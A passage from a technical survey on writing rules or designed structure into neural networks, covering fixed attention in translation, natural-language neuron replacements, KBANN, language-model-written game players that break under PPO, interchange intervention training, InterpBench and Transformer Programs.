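You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, went further and fixed all the self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder. Each head's attention weights follow a bell curve, with 0.40 on the central token, 0.24 on each token beside it, and 0.054 on each token two places away. The encoder's heads centre on the previous and next tokens, and the decoder's on the previous and current tokens.

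They then tried to hard-code cross-attention too. A cross-attention head has to find a position in a different sentence, so they scaled positions by the ratio of the two languages' average sentence lengths. In their English–Japanese data, English sentences average 22.9 tokens and Japanese ones 16.0, a ratio of about 1.43. When the decoder writes token 10 of the Japanese, its heads attend around token 14 of the English.

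| Translation from English | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (small dataset) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing self-attention lowered scores only slightly, but fixing cross-attention as well lowered them by between about 5 and 10 points on most of the language pairs. The rule about sentence lengths predicts word order poorly. An English verb near the start of a sentence may have to appear at the end of the Japanese one, and a head that follows the rule will attend to other words when the decoder needs that verb. A single learned cross-attention head in the decoder's last layer, with no cross-attention in any other layer, recovered most of the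 difference. The network evidently needs some attention that depends on what the words are, but very little of it is enough for most of the benefit.

For Romanian, You and colleagues also tried leaving out self-attention, and the score fell to 27.0. The score was 33.0 with learned self-attention and 32.9 with the fixed heads, so the fixed heads recovered (32.9 − 27.0) / (33.0 − 27.0), or about 98%, of what self-attention contributes. This share depends on the rest of the network. In the version with one learned cross-attention head, leaving out self-attention halved the score, from 30.3 to 15.0.

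When the bell curve was removed and each head copied from one neighbouring token, with no weights, the German score fell only from 30.3 to 29.8.

You et al. suspected that the MLP layers were doing extra work in the networks with fixed heads, so they trained versions without MLP layers. In four-layer models, removing them lowered the ordinary network's score by 1.8 points and the score of the network with fixed self-attention by 3.2. The MLP layers had taken over some of what the learned heads used to do. A high score therefore shows that a network can do without learned self-attention, but it is weaker evidence that the fixed bell curves describe the heads they replaced.

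Fixing the attention also caused losses that hardly affect BLEU scores. The network with fixed self-attention got worse at matching verbs to their subjects as the distance between them grew, as one would expect from heads that attend only to neighbouring words. You et al. also tested whether the German models preferred a correct translation to one that had lost a negation, since a missing "not" changes only one word but reverses the meaning of the sentence. On one type of negation, the ordinary network preferred the correct translation 94.0% of the time, the network with fixed self-attention 91.4%, and the one with all its attention fixed 83.2%.

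### Sentences in place of neurons

A rule such as "look at the previous token" is easy to state exactly. But most neurons in a language model respond to something about the meaning or use of words, and researchers can usually describe these neurons only roughly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether such descriptions are good enough to run part of a model. They mention Barnes's proposal as one of the ideas behind the work, and their experiment resembles the crude version of that proposal, in which a language model stands in for each neuron.

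Paulo and Belrose worked on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The layer's neurons tend to have several unrelated meanings, so they first trained a transcoder, a wider MLP whose neurons are mostly inactive, to imitate the layer. This transcoder has 32,768 neurons, but on any token it keeps only the 32 highest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each active neuron adds its own output vector to the result, in proportion to its activation. The hope is that neurons that are active so rarely will each have one clear meaning.

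Next, a language model read passages where a neuron was active and wrote one sentence explaining what they had in common. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used that explanation to rate a new passage, scoring from 0 to 9 how strongly its last token fitted the explanation. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each. After rescaling these predictions, they kept the 32 highest, substituted them for the transcoder's real activations, and had Pythia predict the next token.

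The written explanations replaced only the part of each neuron that determines when it should be active. Its output vector, which determines how the neuron affects the rest of the model, remained a list of trained numbers. The researchers could also replace some of the neurons and keep the real activations of the others.

They measured Pythia's loss on the next token over 10,000 passages. To show how serious an increase was, they compared it with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

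| Sixth MLP layer | Loss similar to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of its training |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from words | 10–15% |
| Output set to zero | about the same |
| Predicted activations without rescaling | hardly any training |

The share recovered was therefore close to zero. Describing 32,768 neurons and predicting their activity gave a result statistically similar to having no output from the layer. Replacing only the best-explained neurons was little better than silencing the same number of neurons, and replacing randomly chosen neurons was worse than silencing them. Paulo and Belrose ran the same test with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and got similar results.

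The failure partly supports Barnes's argument that bad descriptions should reduce performance, since the errors immediately raised the loss. But the first row of the table shows that the transcoder alone did substantial damage, so even perfect predictions would have left Pythia well short of its original performance. Paulo and Belrose changed only one layer because they expected rewriting all of them to make the model unusable.

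### Why 99% accuracy is too low

The main problem was false alarms. Suppose that Llama correctly recognises 99% of the inactive neurons as inactive. On each token, 32,736 neurons should be silent, so it would wrongly activate

32,736 × 0.01 ≈ 327 neurons

That is ten times the number that should be active. The actual figure was about 80%, which gives more than 6,500 false alarms per token.

Keeping only the 32 highest predictions doesn't solve this, because false alarms compete with correct neurons for the 32 places. If Llama's ratings couldn't separate the two, the 32 places would contain about three correct neurons at 99%, and usually none at 80%. The ratings surely do somewhat better than that. Still, every wrong neuron that takes a correct one's place adds its own vector to the stream, and later layers use that vector as information, so a set of mostly sensible explanations can do more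 harm than adding nothing.

A predictor that ignored the explanations and called every neuron inactive would be right about 99.9% of them. It would also produce no output, and the real predictions barely beat that baseline. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging explanations of rare events.

The usual scores for explanations can hide the same problem. They come from OpenAI's work on labelling neurons, which scored each label by how closely the activity predicted from it matched the neuron's real activity. Paulo and Belrose used a version called detection, which takes less compute and asks a model whether a neuron is active somewhere in a passage. They scored each explanation on 100 passages where the neuron was active and 100 where it wasn't.

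An explanation that identifies every true case and wrongly accepts 20% of the others would give 120 positive answers on the 200 test passages, and 100 of them (83%) would be right. In ordinary use, an average neuron is active on only one token in 1,024. On that many tokens, the same explanation would give one correct positive answer and about 205 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be right. The difference arises because true cases make up a much larger share of the test than of real text. Detection scores are still useful for ranking, since Paulo and Belrose found that explanations with higher scores had fewer false alarms and fewer misses, but a high score doesn't mean that an explanation could replace the neuron.

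### Correcting the predictions

Llama's ratings were far too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose tried to remove the false alarms by rescaling each neuron's ratings to match the distribution of its real activations. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,024, only about the top 0.1% of its ratings stay above zero.

This kept enough of the right activations to be much better than the raw ratings, but it also set many correct predictions to zero. It was also hard to do accurately, because the researchers had ratings for 10,000 tokens per neuron, and an average neuron is active on only about ten of those. With 1,000 tokens, the loss was much worse.

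In one version, Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the neurons' real activations on the same passages used in the test. The rewritten model then did better than one with the layer's output set to zero. They expect that collecting ratings on 100,000 tokens would give a similar improvement without using those activations, but they didn't have the resources to check. The result is better treated as an upper estimate, because it relies on information about the test passages that a working replacement wouldn't have.

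The computation required is itself a serious obstacle. Rating every neuron on 10,000 tokens took about 327 million predictions by a model fifty times the size of Pythia. Running the rewritten layer on a single page of 500 tokens would take another 16 million. Distillation would avoid this computation, but only once the rewritten model works.

Paulo and Belrose mostly blame the explanations, which they think need more detail. For example, "words about courts" may be true of a neuron that responds only to the names of particular judges, but anyone relying on that explanation would expect the neuron to respond throughout a legal text. They suggest showing the explaining model pairs of very similar neurons, so that its explanations have to distinguish between them. However, Llama 3 8B made all the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations were too vague or the model used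 them poorly. A stronger model might make better predictions from the same explanations.

Code avoids the vagueness of a one-sentence explanation if someone can find the right program. Language models found one for Astra's Breakout network, but Astra had written that network to carry out a short strategy. Pythia's sixth layer was trained rather than written, and it may not have a comparably short program.

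## What training does to rules written into a network

Paulo and Belrose put descriptions into a model that had already been trained. In an older approach, people first write what they know into a network, and training then corrects it. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin built such a system around 1990, called KBANN ("knowledge-based artificial neural networks"). KBANN turns logical rules into a network's weights, which ordinary training then adjusts on examples. Another program extracts a new set of rules from the trained network.

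The method in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) is meant for problems where experts have a roughly correct theory. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown how to turn rules into neurons, as Towell and Shavlik acknowledge. Their own contribution was to train the network afterwards.

### From a rule to a unit

Each unit in KBANN outputs a number between 0 and 1:

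output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum of inputs − threshold))

The threshold is a bias with its sign reversed. The output is near 1 when the sum is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below.

For an AND rule, every condition that must be true gets a weight of ω and every condition that must be false gets −ω. The threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For an OR rule, every condition gets a weight of ω and the threshold is ω/2. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well.

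Take the rule "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false". P is 3, so the threshold is 2.5 × 4 = 10:

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and C true, D and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All four true | 12 − 4 = 8 | −2 | 0.12 |

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own AND unit, and an OR unit joins them. If all the conditions fed into one unit, a few true conditions from different rules could together activate it even though no rule was fully satisfied.

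KBANN then adds connections that aren't in the rules, with weights near zero. They have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them if the rules are incomplete.

Units that begin with confident answers are hard to correct. With the usual squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to an output unit's weighted sum is

(output − target) × output × (1 − output)

If the output is 0.99 and the right answer is 0, the slope's factor of output × (1 − output) is about 0.01, so training hardly changes a unit that is badly wrong. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, a loss that treats outputs as probabilities. Its slope at the output is the output minus the target, or 0.99 here. The slopes for hidden units still contain the factor, which shrinks when a unit is confident, so the change helps only at the output.

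### Finding promoters in DNA

The best-known test of KBANN was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. The data contained 53 promoters from bacteria and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Under 14 rules taken from the biological literature, a promoter needed "contact" and the right "conformation", and contact needed certain letters around 10 and 35 places before the start of the gene. The rules accepted only perfect matches, so they rejected all 106 sequences and were right only half the time.

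Training turned these rules into a good classifier. Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports 4 errors in 106 for KBANN and 8 for an ordinary network. Averaging over many training runs, Towell and Shavlik report a 7.5% error rate for KBANN with 80 training examples, about four percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. The advantage was about 20 points when examples were scarce. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final accuracy, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own.

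KBANN's benefit came from its initial weights as well as the connections that the rules specified. A network with the same connections but random initial weights did worse than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network.

Errors in the rules could cancel the benefit of starting from them. KBANN did worse than ordinary training once the researchers reversed 30% of the conditions in the promoter rules, though it tolerated many irrelevant extra conditions. On a larger problem, finding the boundaries of the parts of a gene that cells cut out, it was about two points worse than ordinary training with more than 2,000 training examples. The rules for that problem were sparse and may have kept the network from learning a better solution.

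### Reading the rules back

To see what training had changed, Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, looked for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Their program, MofN, processes each unit in turn:

1. Group incoming connections that have similar weights.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
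3. Delete groups that never affect whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain only the thresholds, to make up for these changes.
5. Write what is left as a rule, and simplify it.

Suppose a unit has four weak connections with weights of about 1.1, three strong ones with weights of about 6.1, and a threshold of 11. One strong connection and all four weak ones add up to about 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong ones alone add up to about 12.2. The weak connections never make a difference, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

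The program extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. The rules still required matches around 10 and 35 places before the gene, but mostly no longer required perfect ones. For example, one original rule required all the letters of CTTGAC, while an extracted rule accepts any three of five of those letters. Another original rule came through unchanged. The conformation rules disappeared. A different learning system that edited the rules directly also dropped them, so the cause is probably the data rather than KBANN.

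The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples, and they were about as accurate on new sequences. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time.

This is good evidence about how the conditions had changed, but weaker evidence about what each unit had come to mean. MofN labels the extracted rules on the assumption that each unit keeps its original meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that the meanings "usually are quite stable", but agreement between the final answers cannot show that every unit kept its meaning.

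Training could also get stuck. In an artificial task with a known correct rule, the researchers started networks from 15 slightly wrong versions of that rule. Seven of these networks couldn't learn even their training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the task reliably from 47% of the possible examples, so in those seven cases the written rule was worse than no rule.

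### The cycle since KBANN

Research that combines logic with neural networks is now called neural-symbolic learning. Later work in this field extended the translation to other kinds of rules. In 1996, for example, Omlin and Giles showed how to make networks with loops encode finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as they read their input. Tracr and ALTA insert rules into transformers, and Cajal combines compiled logic with layers trained to work with it.

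By 2026, language models could do the first and last steps for some small networks, writing the weights from a description and turning them back into a program. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) counts KBANN among the forerunners of this work and examines whether the middle step, training, can improve a network that a language model has written.

### Twenty unpublished games

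Breakout and Go are familiar games, so a model that writes a player for them may be drawing on strategies it has seen. Lehmann instead used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. They show a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and involve tasks such as finding a way through a maze or matching colours within a limited number of moves. Lehmann gave the language models each game's source code but withheld the solutions, about half of the levels (always including the last) and half of the ten drawing styles. The styles change a game's colours, shapes and layout but not its rules.

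In the main test, the models had to set all 57,289 weights of a network with a fixed architecture. Part of this network repeats 128 times per move, which lets information spread step by step across a maze. The models could not train the network, search for weights or simulate the game while constructing them, but they could revise their work up to three times after seeing how it did on the levels they were given.

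GPT-6 Astra's networks solved 56% of attempts at new levels. Networks from three other strong models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, solved 43%, 36% and 33%. Repeating a solution from the most similar known level solved only 2.5%, so the networks were evidently doing more than replaying moves. But Python programs written by the same models solved 97 to 100%. The gap widened with difficulty, since the programs did well at every difficulty while the four models' networks averaged 89% on the easy games, 27% on the hard ones and 0% on the hardest game.

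The best networks mostly worked as their writers described. Lehmann predicted the effects of removing particular components from five of them, and 14 of 17 predictions were right. In a maze game, one network used a "flood fill", which spreads outwards from a starting square to find what can be reached from it. Removing the components assigned to the flood fill cut the network's success rate from 97% to zero.

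### Written weights against learned ones

Lehmann also trained the same fixed network in several ways and compared the results with Astra's:

| How the weights were set | Levels shown to the models | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 80% | 56% |
| Trained to imitate a perfect player | 95% | 11% |
| Trained to imitate Python players written by language models | 92% | 10% |
| Trained with PPO, rewarded for finishing a level | 47% | 8% |
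| Trained to imitate a perfect player on all levels, including the new ones | 94% | 90% |

The last row checks what the network can represent, since those levels were no longer new to it. It shows that good weights exist and that gradient descent can reach them given enough information.

Changing the drawing style hurt the trained networks' scores even more. On familiar levels, the network trained to imitate a perfect player fell from 92% to 13% when only the style changed, while Astra's fell from 79% to 78%. Most of the colour detectors in the written networks treat many colours alike, so they still work with a new palette.

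The language models read the rules, while the trained networks had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and variations on them, so this comparison doesn't show that writing beats learning in general. Lehmann presents the result as a comparison of information. Shuffling colours and rotating boards gave the trained networks more variety, but they then couldn't learn even the levels they trained on within the time allowed.

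### Designs that would not train from scratch

In a further experiment, the language models could design their own networks from a set of simple operations. The four strongest models now succeeded in 68% to 90% of attempts at new levels. Their networks were close to ordinary programs. Of the weights, 93% were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. For example, the networks computed NOT as 1 − min(relu(x), 1) and AND as a product. Lehmann found the same pattern in 21 of the language-task transformers from the iWSP experiments, where about 99% of the weights were zero.

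Python programs limited to similar loops and amounts of computation still did better than the networks, averaging 91% against 79%. They were also faster, with an ordinary program taking about 0.8 milliseconds per move on a processor, compared with about 36 milliseconds for a network.

Astra's network designs trained poorly from random weights, although being trainable is supposed to be an advantage of networks over programs. Lehmann took these designs, one for each game, replaced their weights with random ones and trained them to imitate good players. The networks had solved 89% of attempts at new levels with Astra's own weights, but solved only 1% after this training. They did no better on the levels they had trained on, though the same training methods easily fit the fixed network to those levels.

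The NOT gate illustrates part of the reason. Its output changes only while x is between 0 and 1. Outside that range the slope is exactly zero, so gradient descent has no information about which way to move the weights behind it. In 9 of the 20 designs, at least 99% of the weights had no gradient at the start of training, because an early gate of this kind was inactive everywhere. In other designs, values grew without limit instead. Lehmann allowed up to six hours per network, and a different training method might succeed.

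### After one update

Starting from the written weights avoids this problem, since the network already plays well. Lehmann trained the fixed network this way, using PPO. Some runs rewarded the network only for finishing a level, and others also rewarded progress towards the goal. One update used 8,192 moves.

Averaged over both kinds of run, Astra's networks fell from 61% to 2% on new levels after a single update, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 1%. Further training didn't restore their performance. These averages cover up to six games, but the written networks worked well on only three or four, so the evidence is narrower than the drop suggests.

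To find out why, Lehmann made random changes to 18 written networks and compared the damage. The noise is relative to the typical size of the weights in each block:

| State of the written networks | New levels solved |
|---|---|
| As written | 51% |
| Random noise of one part in 10 million | 31% |
| Random noise of one part in 10,000 | 5% |
| After two PPO updates | 4% |
| After a random change of the same size as those updates | 6% |

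PPO had changed the weights by about one part in 10,000 overall. Random changes of that size were just as destructive, so almost any change that large would have ruined these networks, and the direction of PPO's updates can't be the main explanation.

### How a tiny change does so much damage

Some of the damage comes from changing weights that were set to zero. A weight of exactly zero keeps two parts of a network separate, but the gradient doesn't distinguish a zero that the design depends on from one that doesn't matter. Training can therefore open thousands of unintended connections at once. When Lehmann added noise of one part in 10 million only to the nonzero weights, success fell to 45%, compared with 31% when the zeros were changed too. But at one part in 10,000, sparing the zeros made little difference.

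Large weights that are meant to cancel are another weakness. Suppose a unit compares two signals with weights of 10,000 and −10,000. When both signals are 1, the sum is zero and the unit stays off. If training raises the positive weight by 0.01%, the sum becomes 1 and the unit switches on. Lehmann reports that written networks often rely on large weights and exact cancellation, and that rounding numbers less precisely, without any training, changed the moves of 11 out of 60 networks. The repeated block may make this worse by carrying an error through 128 passes, but no experiment isolated its effect.

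KBANN's units are much less delicate. The AND unit with weights of 4 clears its threshold by 2, so small changes to its weights hardly matter. KBANN also learned from labelled examples. Lehmann's study trained its written networks only with rewards, so it doesn't contradict the earlier successes.

PPO has a possible weakness of its own. It judges each move with the help of a second network, the critic, which estimates how likely the player is to succeed from a given position. The critic starts with random weights even when the player is already good. Part of a move's score is

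reward + 0.99 × (estimate after the move) − (estimate before the move)

If a correct move earns no immediate reward and the critic happens to output 0.3 before the move and −0.2 after it, the move's score is about −0.5, and PPO makes the move less likely. This might well have contributed to the collapse, but Lehmann tested a trained critic only together with other changes.

The networks also choose their highest-rated move when they play, but during training PPO picks moves at random, weighted by their ratings. The written networks solved far fewer levels when their moves were picked this way, so PPO had a worse starting point. Neither scaling down their outputs to correct for overconfidence nor using more precise arithmetic prevented the collapse.

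### Protecting the written part

For KBANN, Towell and Shavlik proposed adding a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their starting values:

penalty = λ · Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the weight that the rules specified and λ sets the penalty's strength. Moving ten weights by 1 each adds a penalty of 5λ, while moving one weight by 10 adds just under λ. The penalty therefore favours a few large corrections over many moderate ones, which should keep more of the original rules readable. They didn't use it in their reported experiments, though they say it helped in other work. It would probably do little for networks as fragile as Lehmann's, because the penalty is almost zero for the tiny changes that destroyed those networks.

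Freezing rules protects them more firmly. In the gene-boundary task, Towell and Shavlik fixed the units that define terms, such as "Y means C or T", because no example could show a definition to be wrong. In the translation models with fixed attention patterns, whole attention heads were fixed, and the remaining parts adapted to them during training.

Lehmann tried a partial freeze with PPO. Training could change only nonzero weights, a penalty discouraged changes in the network's behaviour, and only the critic trained for the first 50,000 moves. The networks ended at 8 to 10% on new levels, compared with 1% under standard PPO and 50% before training. Lehmann applied the three measures together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Simple gradient descent with very small steps preserved more, ending at 22 to 25%, but mainly because it barely changed the weights. Training did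 not beat both the written starting point and PPO from ordinary random weights in any of the 132 combinations tested.

When the instructions required noise tolerance, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote networks that kept most of their success under about 10,000 times as much noise. PPO still ruined these networks because its first update was now 10 to 100 times larger relative to the weights. One likely reason is that noise-tolerant networks use smaller weights, so a step of the same absolute size changes them proportionally more.

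Language models were better at replacing trained weights than PPO was at improving written ones. Lehmann gave two language models, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, networks that almost never succeeded after PPO training. The models raised the success rates to between 27% and 96%, depending on the game. But in 21 of 23 cases they changed more than 99.9% of the weights, so they had essentially written new networks.

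Another option is to leave the written network unchanged and train a second network to correct its output. Lehmann mentions earlier robotics work that protects an existing controller this way, but did not test the method on the written players. Every written weight would stay as designed, but the trained correction would have no specification and could still override the written network.

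## Training a network to follow a designed structure

The training that ruined Lehmann's written game players rewarded them only for how they played, not for following their design. Other researchers have built the design into training. Interchange intervention training adds a term to the loss that measures whether chosen parts of the network have the effects a person assigned to them. Transformer Programs and their successors instead restrict the form of the network so that people can write out the trained network as readable code.

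### Swapping a value between two inputs

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) judge a component by its effect on the network's output. If training only penalised a neuron for outputting anything other than the intended quantity, the rest of the network might ignore the neuron and get its answers some other way. To use their method, people first write a causal model, here a small program with named intermediate variables, and then choose which part of the network should correspond to each variable.

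Take a program that adds three numbers as (x + y) + z. It has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and a designer might assign S to one hidden neuron. Training picks two inputs, called the base and the source, and runs the network on both. It then reruns the base with the neuron's value from the source. For any model M and variable V, the result of this interchange intervention is

IntInv(M, base, source, V) = output of M on the base, with V set to its value on the source

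The same swap in the program gives the right answer for the network to match:

loss = Σ over pairs of inputs: error between IntInv(program, base, source, S) and IntInv(network, base, source, neuron)

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9). The program's ordinary answer for the base is 6. On the source, S is 9, so after the swap the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and the network should too. If the neuron held y + z instead, the network could still get every ordinary sum right by adding x afterwards. But the swap would then put 14 into the neuron, and the network would output 1 + 14 = 15. With squared error, this adds (15 − 12)² = 9 to the loss.

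Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a "causal abstraction" of the network, meaning that swapping a variable in the program always has the same effect as swapping the corresponding part of the network. There are usually too many pairs to check, so researchers sample some and report the percentage on which the program and the network give the same output after the swap. This percentage is called interchange intervention accuracy.

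Their smallest example is a network that computes p AND q, with one hidden neuron assigned to each input:

first neuron = 0.45p + 0.05q

second neuron = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if the two neurons add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. But some swaps fail. If the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0, swapping in the source's first neuron should give "true", because both variables in the program are then true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

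A single training update raised accuracy to 100%, mainly by increasing the large weights and lowering the threshold. The two stray weights of 0.05 didn't change, so each neuron still depends slightly on the wrong input. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this because it measures only the final true-or-false answer.

### Pictures, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on larger networks. In one task, an image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit indicates which of the other three to report. The training images left out certain digits at each position, and the test used those missing combinations. ResNet18, a standard image network, got 0% of the test images right after ordinary training and 93.9% after interchange training.

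This success depended on also swapping values between positions, such as moving the digit recognised at the bottom left to the top right. Without such swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. Cutting and pasting the images themselves gave 90.9%. The network may therefore have benefited mostly from training on digits in new positions, which doesn't require changing its internal values.

A language task more clearly separates the effect of the designed structure from that of varied training data. BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, had to judge whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Enlarging the training data by exchanging phrases between sentences made BERT's answers perfect but left its interchange intervention accuracy very low. The extra data had evidently taught BERT the task without giving it the designed structure. Interchange training brought both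 scores close to 100%. However, the designed structure had only one intermediate variable, which recorded how the verb phrases of the two sentences were related.

The method was less successful when a network had to follow commands in a grid world. For routes in a direction missing from the training data, the network produced the right sequence of actions 0.3% of the time. This rose to 14.7% when the researchers also trained it to predict the program's intermediate values directly. Specifying the intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that a network will carry them out correctly in unfamiliar cases.

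Designers also have to choose which part of the network each variable maps to. With ResNet18, the researchers had to assign each digit to the quarter of an early layer directly above it, and later layers didn't work. With BERT, assigning the variable to the first few layers lowered accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, warns that different mappings can give different results. Software makes the swaps easy to program, and the library *pyvene* (2024) includes a short example for the eighth layer of GPT-2. The designer still has to know where in the network a variable could plausibly go.

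### Parts with no assigned role

Interchange training swaps only the parts of the network that correspond to parts of the design. Suppose the network for (x + y) + z also has two spare neurons that hold 5x and −5x, and both are added to the output. They always cancel, so every answer is right, every swap of S has the designed effect, and the loss is zero. But swapping only the first spare neuron, with the same base and source as before, would change the answer from 6 to 6 − 5 + 20 = 21, when a reader who trusted the design would expect no change.

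Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this happens in practice, with many parts outside the design affecting the output after ordinary interchange training. Their strict version of the method therefore swaps these parts too, and requires the answer for the base to stay the same:

strictness loss = Σ over pairs of inputs: error between the correct answer for the base and IntInv(network, base, source, unassigned part)

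In the example, the squared error would be (21 − 6)² = 225, which would push training to remove the cancelling pair. An unassigned part that always outputs the same number is not penalized, since swapping its output has no effect. The strict method also doesn't specify how the assigned parts encode their values. For example, the neuron for S could hold 2(x + y), as long as later weights halve it.

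### Eighty-six networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a set of test networks meant to be more realistic than compiled ones. The causal model for 85 of the 86 networks was a network compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

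Each new transformer had up to four attention heads per layer, more than the compiled original, so some heads had no role in the design. The researchers mapped each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. They trained the 16 main models until every swap of assigned or unassigned parts had the right effect on a set of validation inputs. Training usually took one to eight hours per model on a single graphics processor.

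They then tested these 16 models in ways that training had not directly covered:

| What they did to parts outside the design | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set one part to its average value | Changed at most 9% of answers |
| Set one part to zero | Usually changed few or none, but up to 100% in one model |
| Set all of them to their average values | Left accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Set all of them to zero | Left accuracy anywhere from 13% to 100% |

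The model that follows the "x"-counting program did worst with average values. None of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Models that sort inputs into categories kept at least 63% of their accuracy in this test.

Some of the damage from setting parts to zero could come from removing constants, which strict training allows parts to contribute. Constants are less likely to explain the damage from setting parts to their average values, because the average of a constant is the same constant. Gupta and colleagues point out that fixing many parts at once can put a network into states it never meets in normal use. They also acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true". When they trained the later models, they swapped about half of the unassigned parts at a time to stop them from acting as backups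 for each other.

The weights look more like those of an ordinary network. For the "x"-counting program, Gupta and colleagues compared how often weights of each size occur, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Compared with an ordinarily trained network, the compiled network scored 6.87 and the strictly trained one scored 0.16. This is a single case, and networks with weights of similar sizes can arrange them quite differently.

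### What InterpBench revealed about circuit-finding methods

Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare five methods. One of them, ACDC, tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. It clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to decide which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two.

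Attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did worst. A refined version that combines gradients from several points did about as well as ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. The gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every check passed, and small gradients would put simple gradient methods at a disadvantage.

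In the real GPT-2, some components outside the circuit that people had identified affected the answers more than some inside it, so a method that finds a different circuit might be right. InterpBench avoids this uncertainty, but each of its networks performs only one small task, whereas GPT-2 has to do many at once.

### Networks that convert into Python

Interchange training requires someone to know the intermediate steps of a task. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) let training choose the steps but allow only parts that they can translate into code. Their transformers, called Transformer Programs, use operations much like those of RASP.

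As in Tracr, the residual stream contains named variables, each with its own dimensions. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes the result to a new variable. The head follows a rule that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value, such as "at position 3, attend to position 2". If several tokens have the matching key value, the head attends to the nearest, and if none do, it attends to the first token in the sequence. A second kind of head counts matches. Each MLP reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

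For example, Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer program to complete sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is the number that followed the earlier "a". The first head copies the preceding token into a new variable, so the position holding "1" also records "a". At the final "a", the second head finds the position whose new variable holds "a" and copies its token, "1". The program completed every test sequence correctly. It learned this method in training, and people can read the method in its code.

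Choosing one variable or one key is an all-or-nothing decision, so training replaces it with a blend, much as Cajal does with if-statements. Every option i has an adjustable score φᵢ and some random noise gᵢ, and its share of the blend is

shareᵢ = e^((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise makes training try different options. The number τ, called the temperature, falls gradually from 3 to 0.01. Ignoring the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 58% and 42% at the start. By the end, the first option's share is nearly 100%. The researchers then keep only the most likely option for each choice and convert the network into a Python program that computes the same function.

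### Accuracy and longer inputs

They tested the method on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP. Inputs had at most eight tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks:

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count how many different tokens share the same frequency | 98.4% | 423 |
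| Sort a sequence | 99.8% | 635 |
| List tokens in order of frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

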